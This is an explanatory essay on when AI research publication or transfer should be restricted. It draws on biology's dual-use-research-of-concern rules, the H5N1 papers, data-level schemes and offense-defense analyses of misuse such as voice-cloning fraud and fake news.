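# Restricting the publication and transfer of AI research: criteria for limits confined to clear potential for misuse or accident

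## What it means to restrict publication or transfer of AI research

Restricting AI research means limiting who gets its results, when they get them, or how much of the work they get. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, call these the distribution, timing and content of a release. A laboratory can send everything to only a few trusted colleagues (distribution), delay a paper until someone has fixed a security flaw (timing), or publish the paper but withhold the code (content).

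AI researchers routinely put most of their work online. The argument for limits starts with results that could help someone commit a crime or mount an attack, or that could cause an accident once people rely on them. People disagree about how much of the field those results make up and who should decide.

### What a project can release

An artefact is anything a research project can release. Artefacts differ mainly in how much work they leave to the recipient.

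- A paper explains a method and reports how well it did. A trained reader can try to rebuild the method from the description.
- Pseudocode sets out the algorithm step by step in plain notation. It removes guesswork about the method, but the reader still has to write the program.
- Code lets the recipient repeat the procedure, given the data, enough computing power and the right settings.
- Data lets the recipient train or test a system of their own.
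- Model weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Whoever holds them skips the training, which is usually the expensive part, and can run the model at once on adequate hardware. They can also alter it, including any safeguards the developer built in. A model has open weights if the developer has published them for anyone to use.
- A working tool needs little or no expertise. If the developer hosts it as an online service, customers get the use of the model while the code and weights stay with the developer.

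*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presents the same idea as a spectrum, from a vague description to source code, trained models and tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reach the same capability, which slows students as much as criminals.

How big is the gap between a paper and its code? Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, collect the earlier attempts to measure it. One researcher, Raff, rewrote the algorithms of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of them. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared both code and data, against 5 of 15 that shared only data. Those samples are tiny, and shared code is no guarantee either: Collberg and Proebsting could run the code of only 48.3% of the 601 computer science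 papers they tried. Still, Raff's figure suggests that withholding the code of a method already described in print raises the price of copying it and often does not prevent it. (These were ordinary papers, whose authors were presumably not trying to hide anything.)

Some developers also publish source code without the hyperparameters, the settings that make training work. Firms may release code and weights but withhold the training data or the evaluation pipeline. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as transparency in appearance only. Because "published" can mean such different things, anyone arguing about restriction has to specify which artefact they mean.

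### Publication and transfer

Publication makes an artefact available to everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) points out that research held back today can still be published next year, but nobody can undo its publication.

Transfer means passing research to particular people, firms or countries, by export, collaboration, hiring or teaching. The sender knows who the recipient is, can attach conditions, and can refuse the next request. The sender cannot take back what the recipient has already learned, but the damage from a bad decision is somewhat limited.

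Two events in June 2026 show how much control a developer keeps by not publishing a model's weights. The White House told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that same month for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. In both cases, customers were getting the use of a model, not the research behind it. But Anthropic could switch its models off only because it hosted them. If it had published the weights, it could not have stopped people with copies from using them.

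### How AI research came to be open

Machine learning's tradition of open publication grew out of a dispute over journal prices. In 2001 the field's main journal, *Machine Learning*, belonged to the commercial publisher Kluwer. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), by its own account, arose from disputes with Kluwer over subscription fees and closed access. *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001) made public the resignation of forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board. Papers had become easier to circulate by then, and the editors supported JMLR, which was free to read.

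The same dispute recurred in 2018, when the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University organised a petition pledging not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. The petition gathered 2,160 names between a Saturday and the following Tuesday, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). By 15 May about 3,000 people had signed, most of them academics, according to Price (2018), *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, listed Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, and Yann LeCun of Facebook among the signatories. The journal replied that it supported preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review) and could coexist with free outlets.

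Dietterich argued that students and staff at poorer universities cannot pay to read or publish, and that science moves faster when anyone can read the latest work and add to it. Nobody in that dispute was talking about dangerous research, but these are still the main benefits of openness that a restriction on safety grounds has to outweigh.

AI researchers increasingly share code and data as well as papers. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share offering open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share offering both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. (The model looked for a link to the code in the text but did not check that the link worked.) The rise began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, and the checklists made no detectable difference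 to its pace overall. Openness in AI looks like a habit that researchers keep without being told to. If so, it is likely to last, but no institution is in charge of the exceptions.

AI researchers have never published everything openly. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish a system others can run, and that when they don't, the reasons are usually practical or commercial.

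### Dual use

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the people who maintain a program can use a method that finds software flaws to locate and fix them, while an attacker can use the same method to find and exploit any that remain. Whether the method helps or harms depends on who gets it first and how fast the defenders can work.

Such restrictions are already in use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can uncover serious security flaws, and the company gave it to a small group of organisations so that defenders could prepare, according to News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

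If dual use were enough to justify restricting AI research, very little of the field would stay open. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to AI as a whole. Surveillance tools, for example, can be used to catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens, and filters can be used to bury fake news or manipulate opinion. Any workable limit must also depend on how likely and how bad the harmful use is.

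Accidents need separate treatment because vetting recipients for good intentions does not prevent unintended harm. Crootof gives the example of algorithms for financial trading or navigation, where an unforeseen error could cause economic havoc or a plane crash.

### Who can restrict

An author can choose not to publish, as Connor Leahy did in 2019 after rebuilding GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI was then holding back. Laboratories can set rules for their staff. Google said in 2019 that it reviews research for potential abuse before sharing it, considering the size of the risk relative to the benefit, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the harm. Conferences and journals can refuse a paper or ask for changes, and some leading computer security conferences already make responsible disclosure a criterion for submission. Funders can attach conditions to grants, and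 Crootof suggests making awards depend on a thorough risk assessment. Governments can classify work, license exports or, as with GPT-5.6, tell a company to wait.

Restrictions on AI research vary widely in reach, depending on who imposes them. An author who withholds a result restricts only their own publication, and a rival team may publish the same result a month later. A government can restrict everyone under its law, but not people outside it.

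Companies can also try to use contracts to restrict what other people publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish. The companies said they were worried about trade secrets. That commercial reason needs a different defence from a claim that publication would help an attacker.

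### The 2018 proposal for review before publication

The first prominent proposal to assess AI research for danger before its release came from Brundage and colleagues. Their report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, civil society groups and OpenAI. They proposed pre-publication risk assessment, which meant analysing what would happen if a capability became widely available and using that analysis to decide how much of the research to publish, if any.

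The model for these restrictions comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw commonly tells the vendor first, waits for a fix, and then often publishes a proof of concept instead of a working attack. The AI research proposed for similar treatment was work on digital security and on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that fool AI systems. One example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would be useful both to fraudsters and to the testers whom companies hire to probe their defences.

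The authors posed all this as a question and asked whether such review would be premature. They also stressed that openness lets researchers build on each other's work, encourages collaboration and helps turn theory into applications. They warned against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is competition, and asked anyone who restricts research to state the reasons publicly so that others can judge them.

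They thought restricting a very small number of papers might do little damage. If restriction became common, the field would need institutions to balance the interests involved, and they imagined bodies that would hold a paper back until safeguards existed while the researchers kept the credit for being first. They expected that limits on sharing code would never fully work, because compliance is imperfect and well-resourced actors can steal what they want. Such limits would help mostly against less capable attackers, and in combination with other measures.

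The most important open question is whether anyone can say in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities are ripe for abuse. If not, a rule that restricts only the clear cases can rarely be applied.

### The narrow-limits position and its rivals

Under the narrow-limits position, AI research should be open to publication and transfer unless it has clear potential for malicious use or accident. Anyone who wants a restriction must therefore show that potential, and a wish to protect a trade secret or a national lead is not enough. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "clear", so people who accept the position can still disagree about most actual cases.

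Full openness, the view that everyone should have access to all AI research, is less restrictive than limiting only research with clear potential for misuse or accident. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, contains versions of both views. Whittlestone and Ovadya set two of its principles side by side. Under one, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". Under the other, it is prudent to restrict access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. This second principle is close to the narrower limits but leaves out accidents.

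Broad restriction, by contrast, would hold research back wherever serious harm is possible, even if the danger isn't yet clear. Crootof sets out the reasoning without endorsing it. Release is irreversible, and nobody can predict how a technique will develop or what people will do with it, so the safe choice is always to wait. She objects that this reasoning always applies. Every result carries some risk of unknown harm, so a strict precautionary rule would hold up useful results along with the rest. The irreversibility argument is also strongest against publication and much weaker against a hosted service that the developer can shut down.

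Much of the disagreement is about facts, and Whittlestone and Ovadya identify three points of dispute. People differ about the risks, with some fearing misuse most and others fearing that secrecy will concentrate power in a few rich laboratories and countries. They differ about whether withholding research works, since another group may soon build the same thing, although even a delay can give defenders time. They also differ about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, which determines whether it is worth building the habits of review early. That last question was speculative in 2019, but it is much less so now that models are finding serious flaws in real software.

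### What leading laboratories still publish in 2026

The biggest companies no longer share their research as openly as they once did, mostly for reasons other than safety. For about a decade, they recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (February 2024) reports that after ChatGPT turned the research into a commercial race, leading firms began asking staff to keep advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

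Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and the most capable models are now the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The developers of several of the largest systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. Competition seems a likelier explanation than safety, since a parameter count is hard to see as a clear hazard.

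Companies still publish AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, but that 12% of those papers reach a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. Coakley and colleagues also find that the number of papers with industry authors at the main conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and that the remaining papers are better documented. They suggest that firms may now publish mainly research that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a pool of 9,439 on generative AI, and found that corporate work increasingly concentrates on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and on testing before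 release.

Open AI development keeps growing. According to Stanford HAI, the code-sharing site GitHub has 5.6 million AI projects, and uploads to the model-sharing site Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. Frontier companies now tend to give access in stages. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers and planned to extend it to paying customers after more safety tests. Xataka points out that such limits also protect a company's lead over its rivals, and that Google itself published Argon's test results, which few outsiders could check.

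## Dual-use research of concern: the narrow category drawn in biology

For more than twenty years, biologists have tried to keep their field open while identifying the small part of it that needs special handling, as the narrow-limits position asks AI researchers to do. They call that part dual-use research of concern. They have written definitions of it, appointed reviewers to apply them, and had one very public dispute over the result.

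### The Fink report and the definition

Concern that published biology research could be misused took hold in 2001. Early that year, Australian researchers published a study on a mousepox strain they had created, which killed even vaccinated mice. That autumn, someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, a 2017 review of US policy, records that some people saw papers like the mousepox study as useful knowledge about disease, while others saw them as a roadmap for terrorists.

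The geneticist Gerald Fink chaired a National Research Council committee on the problem. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, became known as the Fink report. The committee picked out seven kinds of experiment that experts should review before anyone carries them out. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
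- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to use a biological agent or toxin as a weapon.

Each item describes a result, whatever the method or organism. The committee wanted review to start early because scientists usually share much of their work with colleagues and conference audiences before they submit a paper. It preferred voluntary self-governance of publication by scientists to government regulation. It also warned that American limits would give little protection unless other countries adopted them.

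In a 2003 joint statement, editors of major life-science journals agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, but said "we cannot capture it with lists or definitions".

In 2005 the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises federal agencies. The board saw that almost all life-science research could count as dual use, so in 2007 it defined a smaller category called dual-use research of concern. This is research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel.

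The word "directly" narrows the category considerably. A study of how immune cells recognise viruses might contribute to a weapon after years of further work, but nobody could misapply it directly. "Reasonably anticipate" rules out remote possibilities, and "current understanding" means reviewers can change their answer as the science changes.

In March 2012 the government turned the definition into a checklist. Research needed special oversight if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, and fell under one of seven types of experiment. The first five types roughly match the first six on Fink's list. The checklist added two more, making a host population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct agent, and dropped Fink's item on weapons.

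A researcher whose project met both tests had to assess its risks and, if necessary, agree on a plan with the funding agency to reduce them. The plan could limit where and how the researcher communicated the results, or include voluntary cuts to a paper. In extreme cases, the agency could refuse to fund the work or fund it only if it was classified.

The government almost never restricted publication. The National Academies count six manuscripts that the advisory board reviewed between 2005 and 2012. A White House official told the Academies in 2017 that no agency had reported using voluntary redaction under the 2012 policy. The American Society for Microbiology said that 0.04% of the manuscripts its journals received each year mentioned a listed agent, and that it rejected none solely over dual-use concerns. Those numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that reviewers miss them,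 and nobody collects the cross-journal data needed to tell which.

### The bird-flu papers

In November 2011 the advisory board received two papers on H5N1 bird flu. A team in the United States had submitted one to *Nature*, and a team in the Netherlands had submitted the other to *Science*. The US government had funded both teams' work. Each team had identified mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets.

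That December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the experimental details and mutation data that would let someone repeat the work. It also asked for a way to give the missing details to researchers with a legitimate need. Many scientists objected strongly to any restriction on publication.

The board reversed itself in March 2012, after both research teams had revised their papers and supplied more information. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, had also told the board, on legal advice, that it had no authority to redact manuscripts. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing the revised American paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the Dutch paper with further changes to the text. Both were published after revision, the American paper in *Nature* and the Dutch paper in *Science*.

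Both the papers and the available options changed in the four months between the board's opposite answers, so the reversal doesn't prove that experts can't recognise a clear danger. The board's first answer depended on a channel for sharing the details with vetted researchers, which it was still asking the government to create in March. Without that channel or any legal power to withhold the details, the board could do little more than advise for or against publication.

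A month after the vote, a new charter also removed the board's task of reviewing specific experiments that raised novel dual-use questions. The debate moved from misuse towards accidents. After several serious safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014, the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new properties such as easier transmission.

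A 2013 case went better. Researchers in California found what appeared to be a new botulinum toxin with no known antidote, and chose not to release its genetic information. Scientists later found that existing antitoxins could block it. The caution proved unnecessary, but the researchers could still publish the information. Crootof described the same advantage of delay for AI.

### Where US policy stands now

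In May 2024 the White House merged the rules on dual-use research of concern with those for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review under the merged rules, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the merged 2024 policy. They missed the deadline, which the Heritage Foundation criticized in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*. The policy's status was confusing in the interim. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, describes the 2024 policy as rescinded, but it was not formally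 replaced until 20 July 2026. ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, confirms the replacement in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The policy that the United States Government (2026) adopted in July keeps the seven outcomes from 2012 almost word for word but drops the list of 15 agents. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". These can include an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Agencies may no longer fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes with such consequences. If an outcome is only possible, an independent body reviews the proposal and advises the agency, ideally within 90 days.

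The policy's definition of "potential" may help define "clear". Research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely doesn't count. This standard of proof is usable, although the result depends on which experts one asks.

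Most of the control comes before publication, as the Fink committee wanted. Researchers must certify in writing whether their proposals fall in the category, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. ASPR says the policy is not intended to impede publishing, but it encourages journals to consider stricter review for manuscripts in the uncertain group.

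Purely computational research is mostly outside the prohibition. Scientists may develop models and software, and use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent in the laboratory, the ordinary rules apply, even if the agent was designed on a computer. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

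The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter controls, doubts that the shift from a list to a judgement of risk has made the category clearer. He says agencies could implement the policy in ways that range from too permissive to too restrictive, in an account excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects to the breadth of the categories. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

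The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson takes the other side in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), arguing that no number of lists can cover everything biologists might do, so case-by-case oversight of the grey areas is a strength. Wain-Hobson is right about lists. In 2017 the National Academies found the old category too narrow for new fields such as computational modelling and possibly too strict on some work with listed pathogens. But a researcher can check a list of 15 agents in a minute, and can't assess "significant negative societal consequences" that quickly. The government was due to give institutions guidance on applying the policy by 17 November 2026, and the 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place.

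### How much open biology falls inside the category

Official reviewers saw only a handful of papers, so they could not say how much sensitive material was going online. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by screening bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology.

The researchers collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used only their titles and abstracts. They first filtered the preprints by keyword, using agents, techniques and policy terms drawn from the 2024 US policy and an international export-control list, which left 2,361, or 4.5%. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, three covered enhanced pandemic pathogens, and five, which the researchers devised themselves, covered sensitive practical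 details. They flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. It flagged 114 on the dual-use criteria, 142 on the pandemic-pathogen criteria and 53 on the practical-detail criteria. Only 13 papers met the threshold in all three groups.

The 23.2% is a share of only those papers that passed the keyword filter. If the newest 1,000 are typical of the rest, the flagged papers are about 1% of all the preprints collected. That fits the idea of a small category inside an open field, though the keyword filter will have missed papers that use other words.

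A flagged paper is not necessarily dangerous. One flagged preprint studied how bat coronaviruses might jump to other species, which is an ordinary public-health question. No large group of human experts checked the scores, and GPT-4.1's repeated scores for the same paper fell short of the usual standard for reliable conclusions on all 17 criteria. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. The number of papers in the category would probably change a lot with a different judge.

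The method did better on control samples. Unfiltered biology preprints averaged 0.02, and papers from a server for mostly physics, mathematics and computer science averaged 0.001. So the method can separate papers near the category from papers far outside it. That might be enough to decide what a human reviewer should read first, though the method is much weaker at finding the category's boundary.

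### Sorting data by what a model could learn

Sharma and colleagues suggest also using their screen to choose which documents to leave out when training AI models. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues develop a similar proposal further in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026. They want governments to limit access to a narrow band of new pathogen data and leave the rest open. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

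*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, sets out the details. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI system could reasonably be expected to learn from them.

| Level | Viruses concerned | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None: this level holds all other biological data | Nothing that calls for restriction |
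| BDL-1 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi | General patterns in their genomes and proteins |
| BDL-2 | Families likely to be able to cause pandemics in non-human animals | Movement between species, survival in the environment, host range, host susceptibility and evasion of detection |
| BDL-3 | Families likely to infect humans | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures |
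| BDL-4 | Variants from families likely to cause human pandemics | Transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond that of known natural strains |

Controls tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment and take out only checked results.

The organism still matters, but it no longer determines the level of restriction by itself. The plain genome of a human virus belongs in BDL-1, while measurements of how its mutations affect its spread belong in BDL-3 or BDL-4. Data on the anthrax bacterium, which was on the 2012 list of agents, would fall in BDL-0 because all the restricted levels concern viruses.

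There is some evidence that how well a biological model handles viruses depends on its training data. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, did badly at predictions about human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, it got better at predicting ones it had not seen. Leaving data out of a model with open weights therefore protects little if anyone can download the data and train the model on them, which is the main argument for controlling the data themselves.

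The scheme could still draw its lines in the wrong place. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities require data on what viruses do, because genome sequences alone reveal too little, but they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, models trained on BDL-1 data will gain abilities that the upper levels are meant to restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses to test, and they would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

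### What carries over to AI

Biology's list of agents has no obvious equivalent in AI. A biologist and a funder both know when a proposed project involves Ebola virus, but AI researchers mostly develop general methods. A better way to train language models might improve a translation service, a coding assistant and a program that writes malware, so a list of restricted methods would either cover most of the field or miss most of the danger.

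The list of outcomes transfers better to AI, because a reviewer can ask what a model or a piece of code would make possible, as Fink's committee did with experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the capabilities of biological AI models that worry researchers resemble those that biologists singled out after decades of debate about their own experiments.

But review often has to come later in AI than in biology. A virologist who sets out to change which species a virus infects can declare that aim in a grant proposal, while the developers of a general-purpose model often learn what it can do only by testing it after training. Much of the review of general models therefore has to happen between training and release. Early review suits AI projects with a specific aim, such as a system built to find software flaws.

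"Directly misapplied" may be the most useful phrase to borrow from biology for AI research, because it distinguishes between artefacts as well as topics. Nobody can attack a hospital with a theorem about how neural networks learn, but someone could attack one with a working tool that breaks into hospital networks, even if the tool rests on the same theorem. The hard cases, such as model weights, lie between the two.

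Biology also has checkpoints after publication. Someone who reads a dangerous paper still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. US law controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and DNA suppliers screen their orders. This screening is also moving beyond lists. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from 13 October suppliers had to look for sequences with dangerous functions as well as those resembling listed ones, and that the promised guidance had not appeared eleven days before the deadline. Software has fewer such barriers. A published program may be ready to run, which leaves less time to respond if releasing it was a mistake.

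The American biology rules work mainly through federal funding. The National Academies found that the First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to restrict the communication of research it does not fund. An AI policy modeled on the 2012 policy would cover universities with federal grants but miss most of the companies that build the strongest models.

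## When the potential for malicious use is clear

A reviewer of AI research who borrows the biologists' phrase "directly misapplied" still has to decide whether a particular paper, dataset or program qualifies. Splitting that decision into six questions helps.

- How severe is the harm? A program that wins at online poker costs other players money, while one that shuts down hospital networks could cost lives.
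- How specific is the artefact to a harmful use? An app that undresses people in photographs has hardly any innocent use. An image classifier has thousands.
- How much skill, money and equipment would a wrongdoer still need?
- Can wrongdoers already get the same thing somewhere else?
- How much would the release help the people who defend against the misuse?
- How much could anyone undo? Even if a developer can withdraw the release, some victims never recover what they lose.

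A workable reading is that the potential for misuse is clear when a reviewer can give evidence of who would misuse the artefact, what they would do with it, and which obstacle its release would remove for them. Neither severity nor dual use is enough on its own. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argues that researchers regularly publish work whose direct abuse anyone could have foreseen with great certainty.

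### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether publishing dual-use research increases or reduces misuse. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so research can be worth publishing even if publication increases misuse.

On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, which means attackers getting the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. A rival research group might also publish it soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility. If every group expects a rival to publish, no group holds anything back, so each should ask what it would want the whole field to do.

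Attackers also have to understand the research and apply it, and some never read scientific papers or can't follow them. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others still require the reader to find money, equipment and know-how. Defensive research can also help attackers, who may study a detector to learn how to evade it.

These factors imply that publication helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the research but not to discover it. A state agency with its own AI researchers may gain little from a paper, and a petty criminal who can't write code may gain nothing. Who falls in the zone depends on what is released. An original insight helps people who are nearly expert enough to have had it, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who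 can't afford the training. So a reviewer has to consider attackers' skill and resources separately for each part of a release.

Counterfactual possession reduces the benefit of publication to defenders, who might have found the defensive insight themselves or already known about the danger. A warning about one hidden flaw among thousands is valuable, but everyone already knows that criminals could misuse a voice cloner. Defenders must also be able to absorb and apply the research. The benefit then depends on how many more people will work on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to spread. The owner of a website can fix its code once for every visitor, while a defence that relies on people changing their habits may never reach most of them.

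The greater the possible harm, the stronger the result in either direction. Shevlane and Dafoe give no weights for combining the factors. They suggest comparing several ways of releasing the same work, including ones that put extra effort into defensive tools.

They also recommend judging a strand of research instead of a single paper. Some people objected to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, which made it a poor propaganda tool, but later models soon let users specify a headline and other details. A reviewer who looks ahead can catch dangers that a review of one paper would miss. However, this makes it harder to keep limits narrow, because the further ahead a reviewer looks, the more of the field seems to lead to some misuse. A reasonable compromise is to consider only the next obvious improvements.

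### Why software flaws are a poor guide to some AI misuse

Both sides of the argument over releasing GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for telling a vendor about a flaw before making it public. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code, arguing that wrongdoers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

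Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such arguments often work for software flaws. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway.

Other fields lack one or more of these advantages. In 2003 the security researcher Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to give up master-key systems, which building managers find useful. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker to protect against a nuclear attack.

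AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are even harder to change than locks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can fix or would want to. Warning the public about fake text has a similar problem, because people may start to distrust true reports as well.

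Defenders may not be able to rely on detecting fakes. Grover's developers found that once a detector had filtered out some of the model's articles, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many new examples. To catch cloned voices, a telephone company might have to monitor its customers' calls, and it would wrongly flag some genuine callers. Big platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, so they are the defenders most likely to discover a result without the paper. Publication may therefore help weaker attackers more than it helps these platforms.

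Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't count cases, so "significant" is a judgement. Their argument is strongest for fraud and fakes, and weaker for an AI system that finds bugs in software, since ordinary patches can fix those bugs. The 2026 findings about encryption are harder to address, because replacing an algorithm everywhere is slower than patching a program. Flaws in AI systems themselves need separate consideration because, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, they often differ fundamentally from other software flaws.

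### Hagendorff's parameters and DREAD scores

Hagendorff proposes five parameters for reviewing machine-learning research: how large the harm is, how imminent it is, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need, and how aware others are of the misuse. Further questions are what type of harm it is, how likely it is, whether it is permanent, whether anyone can trace its source, and whether victims can get redress. Crootof had suggested many of these, along with the benefits society would lose if researchers withheld the work.

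Hagendorff describes a "low" and a "high" end for each parameter, but "high" doesn't always mean more danger. High magnitude does. Under ease of access, however, the "high" column describes classified knowledge and equipment that is difficult to obtain, which means less danger. "High" skill also means less danger, because only experts can get the knowledge. A reviewer can use the parameters to prompt discussion, but adding up the ratings would not produce a meaningful score.

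A separate scale, like Brundage and colleagues' spectrum, ranks releases by how much they make available, but it places source code closer to a finished product than trained models are. For today's largest models, the opposite order makes more sense because training them is expensive.

Hagendorff also answers the argument that someone else will do the research anyway. Restraint spreads by example, and breakthroughs aren't inevitable, so one can say only that others might do it. A reviewer can try to estimate how likely that is.

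DREAD goes further than Hagendorff by producing a numerical score. Microsoft developed it to rank security flaws in software, and Crootof reports that some researchers have urged people designing machine-learning systems to use it. The reviewer rates a flaw out of 10 on damage potential, reproducibility (how easily an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability (how easily an attacker can carry it out), affected users and discoverability (how easily someone could find the flaw), then averages the five ratings.

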